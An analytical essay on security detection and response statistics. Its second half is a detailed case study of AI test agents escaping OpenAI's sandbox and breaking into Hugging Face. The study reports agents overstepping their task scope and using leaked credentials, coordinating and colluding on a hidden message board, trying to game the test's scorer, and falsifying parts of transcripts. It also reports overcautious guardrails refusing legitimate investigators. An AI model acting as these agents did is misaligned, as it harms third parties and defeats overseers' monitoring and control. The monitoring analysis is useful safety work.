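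Criminals moved much faster. Some groups specialize in breaking into networks and then hand the access to a second group, which steals data or installs ransomware (software that encrypts files until the victim pays). The median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in itself. The second group may not use them until later, so the 22 seconds is not the time until damage begins. But a company that once had a working day to clean up a minor infection before a more dangerous group got access no longer has that time.

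Mandiant therefore advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as high priority, which could take a lot of work. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* (2026) estimates that a typical organization generates about 450,000 security alerts of all kinds a year, or more than 1,200 a day. At five minutes each, checking them all would take over 100 hours a day. Intezer sells software that does this checking automatically.

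### More victims noticed, but the median rose

Dwell time rose even though victims detected 52% of the 2025 intrusions themselves, up from 43% the year before.

Part of the answer is that the 52% counts who noticed first, and a company can be the first to notice after four months. The mix of cases matters too. Suppose an investigator handles nine cases a year, some criminal and some espionage:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
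|---|---|---|
| Dwell time of each criminal case, in days | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 2, 4, 6, 9, 12 |
| Dwell time of each espionage case, in days | 100, 140 | 80, 90, 110, 120 |
| Median for criminal cases | 8 | 6 |
| Median for espionage cases | 120 | 100 |
| Cases that the victim noticed first | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Median for all nine cases | 10 | 12 |

Victims noticed both kinds of intrusion sooner in the second year and noticed more of them without outside help. The overall median dwell time still rose because there were four espionage cases instead of two.

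Mandiant explains the real figures in a similar way, saying the rise probably reflects the number of espionage and North Korean cases. Espionage groups made up 16% of the "threat clusters" (sets of activity that analysts attribute to the same attackers) it observed in 2025, up from 8%, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. One cluster can be behind many cases, so these percentages don't show how the mix of cases changed. Kutscher, a vice president at Mandiant, attributes the rise to attackers getting better at evading defenses. Both explanations may be right. To separate them, we would need the median for each kind of case in both years, as in the invented example.

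Better detection can also raise the median directly. If new monitoring uncovers a spy who got in 400 days ago and would otherwise have stayed hidden, a 400-day case enters the statistics.

### Why a falling median can mislead

The long decline in dwell time before 2025 has similar problems. Ransomware gangs want their victims to know about the attack so they can demand money. In the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, victims first learned of the attack from the attackers 44% of the time and noticed it themselves 41% of the time. A ransom note ends dwell time just as an alert would, but by then the files are already encrypted.

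Suppose a gang used to spend 20 days in a network before encrypting it and now needs only 5. If its victims always learn of the attack from the ransom note, dwell time falls by 15 days even though detection hasn't improved and the damage hasn't decreased. In Schwartau's terms, D has shrunk only because P has.

Attackers seem to have sped up. The security company Sophos measures how long they take to make their first attempt on Active Directory, the system that manages accounts on most Windows networks. Sophos (2025) reported a median of 11 hours. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reported 3.4 hours and found that the time from that attempt to detection had grown by 16%. Sophos attributes the low overall dwell time of 3 days to both faster attackers and faster defenders.

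Sophos reported a dwell time of 3 days and Mandiant reported 14 over roughly the same period, a gap that probably has more to do with their clients than with their skill. Of the organizations in Sophos's 661 cases, 84% had fewer than 1,000 employees, and 69% of the cases came from clients whose systems Sophos already monitored. Neither company sees intrusions at organizations that hire another firm or handle the problem alone.

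Dwell-time statistics leave out intrusions that are never discovered. Intezer found that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert labeled low-severity or informational, which a busy team might never open. Those incidents appear in the data only because a person or software investigated them. At a company that ignores such alerts, the same intrusion would have no recorded dwell time and couldn't raise the median.

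Investigators may also underestimate how long an intrusion lasted if they date it from the earliest surviving record. Excluding the attackers' own tools, missing logs were the second most common problem in Sophos's cases, and some firewalls kept records for only seven days or even 24 hours by default. Mandiant warns that the usual 90 days of logs don't go back far enough to show how attackers conducting long-term espionage got in.

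For these reasons, the fall from 416 days is weak evidence that companies detect intrusions better than they used to. Some of the fall probably reflects real improvement, but Mandiant's median can't show how much.

### Breach costs and the 200-day line

Dwell time matters here only if it affects damage. The usual source on that is IBM's annual study of breach costs, for which the Ponemon Institute interviews staff at organizations that have had a breach. The 2026 edition covers 602 organizations. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives an average cost of $5.65 million for breaches that lasted more than 200 days from start to containment, 31% more than the $4.32 million average for shorter ones.

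SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) says the average breach in IBM's study lasted 247 days, including 183 before anyone identified it. The 183-day figure is far longer than Mandiant's 14 days, partly because IBM reports a mean, which a few very long cases can raise greatly. Also, 45% of IBM's breaches came from human error or IT failure, and a misconfigured database may sit open for months with no intruder to notice.

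SecureWorld attributes the difference in cost "almost entirely" to how fast organizations found and closed the breach, but IBM's method can't support that claim. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* states that its sample isn't scientific, that margins of error can't be applied to it, and that characteristics left out of the analysis might explain some of the results. The costs are partly estimates, and the study excludes very large breaches. The largest breach in the 2025 edition involved 113,620 records.

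A breach that reaches many systems takes longer to investigate and costs more to repair, even if the extra days do no harm themselves. IBM also counts the investigation as part of the cost, so a long investigation raises both the breach's measured duration and its cost.

Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme reviewed research of this kind in *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021). They treat harm as the result of three things that nobody can observe directly: how much attackers threaten an organization, how much it has exposed to them, and how good its security is. A study that measures only security can understate or overstate its benefit. A bank attracts more attacks than a bakery and buys more monitoring, which could make monitoring look harmful. A well-run company may have good monitoring and also do everything else well, which makes monitoring look better than it is.

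*IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Underhill, 2026) reports that organizations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work had breaches that were 65 days shorter and cost $1.93 million less than those of organizations that used none. Speed can't account for all of that saving, because it exceeds the $1.33 million difference between breaches lasting more than 200 days and shorter ones, two groups whose average durations probably differ by much more than 65 days. Companies that can afford extensive automation probably have other strengths too. *Policy without control* (Emerging Europe, 2026) points out that IBM sponsored, analyzed and published the study and sells the kinds of products that its findings favor.

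IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) also expresses the average cost of $4.99 million as $1,100 an hour, which is roughly the total divided by the 183 days before identification. This rate makes every hour look equally expensive, which is misleading when a theft finishes within an hour. Even then, customers could still get an earlier warning if the breach were contained sooner.

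The average cost of a breach also varies with who discovers it. In the 2025 edition, breaches cost an average of $4.18 million when the organization's own security team found them and $5.08 million when the attacker revealed them. IBM suggests that those attackers had more time to do damage. But attackers who reveal a breach are often demanding money and have usually stolen or encrypted something worth paying for, so their attacks would probably cost more than average no matter how soon the victim noticed.

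IBM's Cost of a Data Breach study doesn't settle whether prevention or detection saves more. Cycode's *What the IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report Means* (2026) emphasizes that the largest saving among 30 factors, $253,805, was associated with DevSecOps, the practice of building security checks into software development. Cycode sells DevSecOps tools. In 2025 the saving was $227,192 for DevSecOps and $212,061 for software that collects and analyzes security logs. That difference of about $15,000 means little because the study gives no margins of error, IBM examined each factor in isolation, and many companies have both.

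### Companies with and without monitoring

The 2026 Sophos report allows a more direct comparison between clients who pay for managed detection and response and clients who call Sophos only after something has gone wrong. In managed detection and response, outside analysts monitor a client's systems around the clock and act on alerts. Median dwell time was 2 days for the monitored clients and 5 days for the others.

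The mix of attacks differs between these groups. In the previous year's data, ransomware accounted for 65% of the emergency cases and 29% of the monitored ones, according to SC Media's *MDR vs IR*. Monitoring may have stopped some intrusions before they became ransomware, which is the benefit its supporters claim. But a company without monitoring may never notice a small intrusion and has little reason to call for help until its files are encrypted, which would produce the same difference even if monitoring stopped nothing.

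The gap has also narrowed since the previous year, as median dwell time rose from 1 day to 2 for monitored clients and fell from 7 days to 5 for the others. The overall median, which depends on how many clients from each group Sophos includes, rose from 2 days to 3, although Sophos describes the new figure as a decrease.

The time attackers take to steal data is a more useful number. Sophos found that they typically took data about 79 hours after the attack began, and less than two hours before anyone detected it. In Schwartau's terms, P was more than three days, and detection came only slightly too late. If this is right, detecting conventional intrusions half a day earlier could prevent many thefts, provided someone responds immediately.

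A less encouraging explanation is that the theft itself may have set off the alert, or the attacker may have stolen the data and then launched ransomware, which revealed the attack. In either case, the defenders weren't close to catching the intruder beforehand, and somewhat better sensors might not have helped. Sophos also found that 79% of data thefts and 88% of ransomware launches happened outside business hours, when staff might not see an alert until morning.

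Sophos concludes that "prevention still beats detection", a notable concession from a company that sells monitoring, though it also sells preventive products. Its cases can't really test this conclusion because they leave out every attack that prevention stopped completely. They therefore don't show how many such attacks there were or what it took to stop them.

Insurance claims put a price on the damage. Sophos' *Cyber insurance* (2025) announced a study that the company had commissioned, covering 282 claims from 232 organizations. According to Adam, in *ROI の定量化* ("Quantifying ROI"), the median claim depended heavily on what the organization had in place when the attack came:

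| Protection at the time of the attack | Claims | Median claim |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint protection only | 83 | $3 million |
| Endpoint protection and detection tools | 129 | $500,000 |
| Endpoint protection and managed monitoring | 70 | $75,000 |

Endpoint protection is software that blocks malicious programs on individual computers. The study is more careful than a simple comparison because it used statistical models to adjust for industry, size, type of policy and general level of security. Other factors are also unlikely to explain all of a fortyfold difference.

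It could still be a large overestimate. The study included only attacks that led to a claim, and monitoring may add small claims. Suppose a monitored company catches an intruder on the first day and claims $20,000 for the investigation, while an unmonitored company never notices the same intruder and claims nothing. The small claim lowers the monitored group's median, even if that group's worst losses are no smaller. Adam, who works in marketing at Sophos, attributes the low claims to fast detection and response, but the study doesn't report how long either took.

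The most informative results are probably those for organizations that had detection tools but no monitoring service. Their claims were the least predictable, and in a model of ransomware attacks they took 55 days to recover, compared with 40 days for organizations with only endpoint protection and 3 days for those with managed monitoring. Adam's explanation is that the tools depend on people with the skill and time to use them. This fits one of CISA's exercises, in which an organization received alerts but nobody acted on them.

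In IBM's 2026 study, however, internal teams identified and contained breaches about 15% faster than external providers did, according to Underhill. This comparison has the same weakness as Sophos's, because organizations with capable teams of their own probably differ in other ways from those that have to hire help.

### Hardening and monitoring in insurance data

Marsh McLennan, which owns a large insurance broker, has data that cover prevention as well. Clients answer a questionnaire about their security, and the company compares their answers with later claims. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, examined 12 kinds of control. Computer Weekly reported how many times less likely a successful attack was at organizations that had each one:

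- hardening, 5.58 times
- privileged access management, 2.92 times
- endpoint detection and response, 2.23 times
- logging and monitoring, 2.19 times
- patching serious vulnerabilities, 2.19 times

Hardening means closing unneeded services and replacing weak default settings. Privileged access management restricts powerful accounts. Both are close to secure design. For example, removing a support agent's bulk export tool would be hardening. Marsh McLennan (2023) said that hardening led "by a wide margin".

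Two years later, Marsh McLennan (2025) ranked endpoint detection and response first, followed by logging and monitoring, staff training, and incident response planning. Hardening wasn't in the top four, while training had been among the less effective controls in 2023. Attackers' methods and the controls clients already had may have changed between the two rankings. The rankings may also measure different outcomes, since the 2025 one concerns claims for breaches. One year's ranking is therefore not enough for a company to choose between hardening and monitoring.

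Woods and Böhme's point about well-run companies applies strongly here. Suppose that 5% of 100 careful companies and 20% of 100 careless ones have an incident each year, and that monitoring makes no difference to either group. If 80 of the careful companies have monitoring but only 20 of the careless ones do, then 8 of the 100 monitored companies and 17 of the 100 unmonitored ones have an incident. Monitored companies appear 2.1 times less likely to have an incident only because more of them are careful, and that ratio is almost the one Marsh McLennan found.

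This doesn't rule out a real effect, but it does show that such a number can arise easily without one. Marsh McLennan also found that organizations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Rehearsal can't keep an attacker out, but it may help a team contain an intrusion before it becomes serious. Or the difference may arise because careful companies are more likely to rehearse.

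The insurance data also measure how often claims occur, not how large they are, so they miss part of what detection does. If monitoring stops an intrusion in the first hour and the company files no claim, the rankings treat the incident as prevented, when monitoring actually limited its damage. If monitoring cuts a loss from $3 million to $500,000, the claim counts the same as it would have at the full amount.

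### Alerts that AI agents set off

Statistics on agents are newer and come mostly from security alerts. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, examined about 16.9 million alerts from companies that use Intezer's software. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, involved AI tools or agents. The monthly number of these alerts rose by 685% from February to June 2026, though some of the growth may have come from customers Intezer added during the study.

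Fishbein classified 94.1% of these alerts as noise, 5.8% as unsafe use and 0.02%, or about 15 of 73,000, as real attacks. At five minutes per alert, a team checking them all by hand would spend about 400 hours for each real attack. The precision is about a hundredth of the 2% in the base-rate example.

The real attacks were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, such as a fake invitation to an OpenAI event, and none of them came through a company's own agent.

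The noise came mainly from detection rules written before agents existed. Coding agents open command shells, read stored credentials and download software, as intruders do. The genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop program set off an alert for "Ransomware Operations". At one customer, a single rule produced 55% of critical alerts because a developer's agent was unpacking files to set up its working environment. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) describes the same problem in data from Sophos customers, where some agent activity was indistinguishable from an attacker's.

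These figures show how poorly older detection rules suit AI agents' behavior. They don't measure how well a detector designed for agents would perform, and most of them concern coding agents on employees' computers. A support agent with three tools has a much narrower range of normal behavior, which should make unusual actions easier to recognize.

The main risk in the unsafe 5.8% was agents running with a setting that lets them act without asking the user's permission. In one case, an agent that needed a single access token copied every password stored on a Mac into a temporary file. No attacker was involved, but one who had injected instructions into the agent could have stolen the passwords from that file. The same setting was the largest source of false alarms, so a team that silenced those alerts would miss its riskiest agents. A better remedy is to forbid the setting, or to run the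 agent in an isolated environment, as Fishbein recommends. Isolation also makes it easier to tell the agent's actions from the user's.

Intezer's software closed 81.7% of the alerts without human review and sent 5.4% to a person. Intezer sells that service, and Fishbein doesn't report how many of the closed alerts an independent reviewer would have kept open. The count of real attacks may also be too low, because an agent that leaks data through its approved email tool may not set off an alert. Fishbein notes that employees rarely set one off when they share company data with AI services.

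### How many companies monitor their agents

IBM's 2026 study provides the closest figure to a count of monitored agents. Baker Donelson reports that 46% of the organizations in the study secure "non-human identities" in their AI work, meaning the accounts and keys that software, including agents, uses to reach other systems. Only 36% of those organizations monitor how the identities behave, which is about 17% of the whole sample.

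This figure is only a rough guide, because it counts organizations, all of them recently breached, and doesn't measure what share of their agents they monitor. Some may record agents' tool calls without monitoring identities, and others may monitor identities but have nobody who acts on the alerts. Still, IBM also found that half of the same organizations use AI agents to hunt for threats or respond to them, so many more seem to use agents for security than monitor the agents they have.

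Weak monitoring also makes the cost figures for attacks on AI less reliable. IBM puts the average cost of a breach involving prompt injection at $5.89 million. In 2026, 21% of the organizations, or about 126, reported a breach of an AI model or application. In the 2025 edition, 17% of such incidents involved prompt injection. If that share held, the average rests on about 20 organizations, all of which had discovered the breach. A company that doesn't monitor its support agent might learn of a leak only when customers complain, and IBM's interviewers would never hear about a small theft that no customer noticed.

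## The intrusion from OpenAI's evaluations into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated network and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed them. Both companies later published detailed timelines, which show how detection and response worked at each company during the attack.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes without direct internet access. It left out some of the safeguards it uses in its commercial products, to measure what the models could do without them. The sandboxes could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. That server had its own internet connection, and the agents found flaws that let them use that connection.

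Many of the agents had tasks that may be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they used the package server as a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board during the July attack, about 700 of which helped attack Hugging Face. The three, who work for the AI risk research organizations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

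The untrusted text these agents followed came from each other, not from an outside attacker as in the support-ticket example. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization.

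### The alert of June 27

Agents first reached the internet through the package server on May 26. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that the rules didn't allow. That evening, agents in another research project used Hugging Face users' exposed login tokens to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack, but it was an early example of agents using other people's credentials on Hugging Face.

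At 20:15 UTC on June 26, agents gained administrator access to the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the internal network for machines that would respond. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

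The agents continued for another week, until their activity crashed the server late on July 4. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorized administrator account, and they opened a security incident at 19:50. They took the server offline later that day and revoked the agents' credentials.

The timestamps in OpenAI's technical report give these times for the main episodes:

| What the agents gained | When (UTC) | First noticed | Dwell time | Response time | Exposure time |
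|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | May 26, 18:24 | Late May | Days at most | About 40 days | About 40 days |
| Administrator access to the package server | June 26, 20:15 | June 27 | 4 to 28 hours | 8 to 9 days | About 9 days |
| Internet access again | July 8, 00:06 | July 19, 12:03 | 11.5 days | 5.6 hours | 11.7 days |
| Administrator access again | July 13, 08:46 | July 19, 12:03 | 6.1 days | 5.6 hours | 6.4 days |

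The first two exposure times end when responders took the server offline on July 5, and the last two end when they began stopping the test runs at 17:37 on July 19. The dwell time for June is a range because OpenAI does not give the hour of the alert.

A perfect detector that fired at the moment of compromise in June would have shortened the nine-day exposure by at most 28 hours, or about 13%. Stopping the run an hour after the actual alert would have cut the exposure to between 5 and 29 hours. It would also have come before some of the harm, because agents are first confirmed to have run their own commands on the package server at 04:55 on June 29, at least 29 hours after the alert. OpenAI had more than a day to stop the run before then and didn't try to.

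In CISA's exercise, real alerts got lost among thousands of false ones. Here, someone read the alert, investigated it and correctly worked out much of what was happening. OpenAI doesn't say why the staff then let the run continue. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so the staff may have thought a network scan coming from it was the test working as intended.

Information also got lost between teams. The late-May observers and the June 27 responders knew about the message board, but OpenAI says the board's existence wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled the incident on July 5. Those leaders removed the shared credential that agents had used to gain access, blocked the known route to administrator powers, and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on July 6.

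That containment lasted less than 47 hours. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on July 6. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on July 8. An alert on the refused attempts might have warned the company 35 hours earlier that the problem wasn't over.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the May sighting and the June alert among the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but uses "should" in the summary it published the same day. "Should" seems right for June 27, because responders already knew that agents were moving through the network in ways nobody had intended.

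### Eleven days without an alert

The July failure was mainly one of detection. The agents regained internet access on July 8 and first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on July 11. OpenAI had about 76 hours in between to notice them and stop the tests, but none of its monitors raised an alert.

OpenAI did have a suitable kind of monitor. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they act, and in chain-of-thought monitoring, another model reads that text for signs of cheating, theft or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these tests, so the riskiest agents had less monitoring than ordinary ones.

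An alert finally came at 12:03 on July 19. It concerned unusual use of the package server's credentials in a separate attack on OpenAI's own research systems. The intrusion into Hugging Face had ended almost six days earlier, so OpenAI's detection prevented none of the damage there.

OpenAI's responders then began stopping the runs in 5 hours and 34 minutes, far faster than in June, but the agents still did much of their damage to OpenAI within that time. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they had begun reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection might have used those credentials to interfere with the sensors, although OpenAI doesn't report that these agents did. After another hour and a quarter, the agents had full control of one of the underlying machines, and they then gained administrator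 access to the cluster of machines it belonged to.

The earlier compromise also made this one easier. On July 13, agents stole the key that the package server used to sign its access credentials. They left copies of it in a part of the server that anyone in the test environment could read. Six days later, agents running on a different model found the key and used it to make themselves administrators. If OpenAI had detected the theft on July 13 and replaced the key, the later agents would have needed another way to become administrators.

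The two companies connected the incidents almost by accident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them, as Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI therefore learned what its agents had done partly from Hugging Face's records, nine days after the break-in.

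### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

The agents got into Hugging Face by uploading malicious datasets, which the company's software processed automatically. They obtained the first internal data on Saturday, July 11. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's report, the agents' last action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, July 13, after the security team cut network access. The exposure time was just under 58 hours. Some accounts give four days or more because they start on July 9, when the agents were still preparing the attack from a customer's application on another cloud service.

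The two companies' timelines together show how the damage built up:

| Hours after the first internal data | What the agents had obtained |
|---|---|
| 0 | Credentials from one of the servers that process datasets |
| 11 | The ability to run their own commands on such a server |
| 18 | Administrator access to several internal clusters |
| 36 | Database, messaging and cloud credentials from servers in four regions |
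| 44 | Copies of private source code |
| 58 | Nothing further, because the team had cut access |

This attack was much more like the memory entry in the support-agent example than the single email, because it took many steps over a weekend. A response at almost any point would have prevented some of the damage. If the team had cut access on Saturday afternoon, before the agents could run commands, the damage would probably have been limited to little more than the first set of stolen credentials. Cutting access as late as Sunday evening would still have saved the source code.

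Hugging Face's sensors recorded the attack. According to noze's summary, several security layers produced signals, including the monitoring of running programs and the system that collects security logs, but nobody raised the priority of the alerts, so nobody connected the signals during the attack. The security company Kaspersky is more critical in its reading of the same report. Its *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* points out that the defenses blocked many attempts over several days and nobody followed them up. It attributes this to a common habit of logging blocked attacks as routine information, on the assumption that a blocked attack is over. In this case, the agents kept trying after they were blocked until something worked.

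Hugging Face attributes this to the volume of events. According to passages of its report reproduced in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the defenders had to connect "thousands of low-signal events across several systems", with the successful steps hidden among thousands of failures. SANS similarly describes probes that each fell below the threshold for escalation. The company later counted 7,677 actions on July 11 alone, or about one every 11 seconds. At five minutes per action, an analyst would have needed about 640 hours to review them.

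The volume of events is only a partial excuse, because a burst of failures is itself unusual. Kaspersky recommends automatically raising an alert's priority when errors or blocked requests climb well above their normal level, which would have made the agents easier to detect as they kept trying. It also notes that the agents used an internal machine's credentials from a computer outside the company. Legitimate work should rarely do that, so a rule to detect it would produce few false alarms and wouldn't require anyone to piece together thousands of events. The rule would have fired only after the agents had stolen credentials, but most of the damage in the table came later.

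The accounts differ on how well AI-assisted detection worked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the attack ended, credits language models that separate real signals from daily noise in security records, and says that linking those signals flagged the compromise. Kaspersky says that the software detected the attack but failed to get the operators' attention. Both can be true if the models connected the signals correctly but nobody looked at the alert right away. Hugging Face's announcement that a serious alert now pages a responder within minutes, "any day of the week", supports this reading.

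None of these accounts gives the hour of the first alert, so we can't divide the 58 hours into dwell time and response time, although we can for OpenAI. It's also unclear whether the triage software shortened the intrusion. Without it, the attack might have gone unnoticed for weeks, or an ordinary rule about misused credentials might have caught the agents on Saturday.

AI's contribution was clearer after the alert. Hugging Face used language models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, and says the models did in hours what would normally take days. This helped the team decide which credentials to replace. The agents had disguised the data they sent out, and noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the team found after decoding the traffic. Revoking only the secrets found by the plain search would have left the attacker with working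 credentials.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack commands with commercial models from other companies, but the models refused because their guardrails couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run on its own machines. The guardrails' false positives delayed the response, and tests of how well guardrails stop attacks don't measure this kind of delay.

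Even with these tools, Hugging Face couldn't rebuild the full timeline from its own records. The team relied heavily on logs it recovered from the agents' outside base while fighting off the intrusion. A company without access to the attacker's logs would have known less about what happened.

Cutting network access ended the attack, but Hugging Face still had to close the flaws in its dataset processing, revoke credentials and rebuild the compromised machines. According to SANS, it rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure because responders couldn't tell the hacking test's stray code from real malware. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists measures that worked, including replacing credentials on a large scale and using AI to reconstruct the timeline. Hugging Face's team reviewed that paper, so its judgment isn't fully independent.

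### Why the damage stayed small

OpenAI reports that its agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they reached was five datasets with solutions to hacking tests. They also read some records of customers' searches and an internal database. They did not change the database, and network records show that they did not copy it in bulk. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or software packages.

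The companies' accounts differ slightly on whether agents changed the source code. OpenAI says that agents modified a private repository and proposed a change to it, which was closed without being merged. In noze's summary, a review found no unauthorized changes. The review may have covered only the code that remained after the agents' temporary branch was gone.

Some of this restraint came from the agents themselves, not from detection. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and that whenever it made a destructive request to the cloud provider, it used a setting that only simulates the action. Some agents refused to join the attack after reading the message board, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. An extortion gang with the same access for 58 hours would probably have looked for customer data to steal or encrypt.

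The attack was also slowing before anyone cut it off. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the test runs had ended by the morning of July 12, including those of all the agents they had identified as central coordinators. noze's daily counts work out to about 320 actions an hour on July 11, 160 on July 12 and 80 on July 13. If that trend had continued, another day might not have added much to the attack.

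But the number of actions is a poor measure of harm. The agents copied the source code early on July 13, when they were much less active than on Saturday. They also still held working credentials, which later agents could have picked up from the message board, as the agents at OpenAI did with the signing key. Replacing the credentials ruled that out, so Hugging Face's response probably prevented some further damage, though these records don't show how much.

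### Testing a monitor on an attack it already knew

OpenAI says that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". OpenAI also tested auto-review, a feature of its coding agent Codex in which another model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. It can block a risky call or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

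The first claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." A monitor that reads reasoning should be able to catch that easily. The replay also shows that a sensor recorded the evidence.

The monitor's success on this incident is still weak evidence of how it would do on the next one. While investigating, OpenAI used what it learned to improve the monitor's ability to find the kinds of behavior that had occurred. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that work went into the version now in use, but every decision about that version came after people knew what the agents had done. Success was close to certain, as it is for any detector tested on the examples used to tune it. Testing the monitor on different attacks, preferably ones designed by outsiders, would give better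 evidence.

The technical report also gives no false positive rate. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs in its investigation, and a rate of just 0.1% across that many runs would produce thousands of false alarms. Without the rate, catching the July attack more than a day in advance doesn't show that the monitor separates attacks from ordinary runs, because a monitor that flagged every run would also have caught it.

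Paging staff only helps if someone stops the agents. OpenAI received a warning on June 27, about two weeks before the breach, and its staff decided to let the run continue. That alert concerned an earlier compromise, so acting on it might not have prevented the July attack. But the replay measures dwell time and leaves out response time. It therefore assumes that someone would have responded correctly to a warning in July, although OpenAI hadn't done so in June.

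Future agents might also behave differently under a monitor. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them, by making one command look like another. OpenAI says none of the tampering it saw changed the logs its monitors read. The agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer and showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. An agent that expected someone to read its reasoning might be less candid, and then a replay of the July logs would overestimate the monitor's chance of catching it.

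The claim about auto-review has a different weakness, because "most" may not be enough when hundreds of agents share what they learn. Even if the reviewer reliably caught most methods, one that it missed could spread through the message board and work for every agent.

OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. This preventive effect is large if it holds, but a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face.

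Outsiders haven't confirmed these results. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work. OpenAI says that advisers including the security company CrowdStrike validated its key findings, but doesn't say whether those findings included the replays.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's most relevant change is a new rule for responding to alerts. OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A pause should therefore come no more than an hour after detection.

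On July 19, a pause within an hour of the alert would have come by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents started reading the 956 secrets. On June 27, it would have cut the exposure from nine days to at most a little more than a day. The same rule would have made no difference between July 8 and July 19 because there was no alert, so it depends on the expanded monitoring to produce one.

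The rule also means that on-call staff now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it and didn't think they had one. This makes it harder to explain away an alert as part of the test, but each false alarm that staff can't resolve in half an hour interrupts somebody's research. If that happens often, staff will be under pressure to declare alerts false. OpenAI would need to publish how often its staff pause runs, and how many of those pauses turn out to be unnecessary, before anyone could judge whether the rule works.

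Other parts of the response are unfinished. The technical report lists several items under "Changes made" but describes them as still in development, including tools to halt a whole category of tests at once and clearer triggers for escalating bad behavior. OpenAI is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. It already requires chain-of-thought monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, can use tools in training or tests.

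OpenAI strengthened prevention as well as detection. On July 20 it cut the research sandboxes off from the package server and initially blocked all their outgoing traffic. It now requires high-risk code to run in separate virtual machines with two independent layers of network restrictions, so one compromised service should not open a route to the internet. It is also adding decoys, and it plans to have its own models attack these boundaries regularly to test them. Regular testing matters because the boundary that failed in July had passed earlier tests.

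*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company had also paused some aspects of training. On August 26, OpenAI said that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, was still on hold while it tested the new safeguards on smaller runs.

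## Incidents over in minutes and intrusions that lasted months

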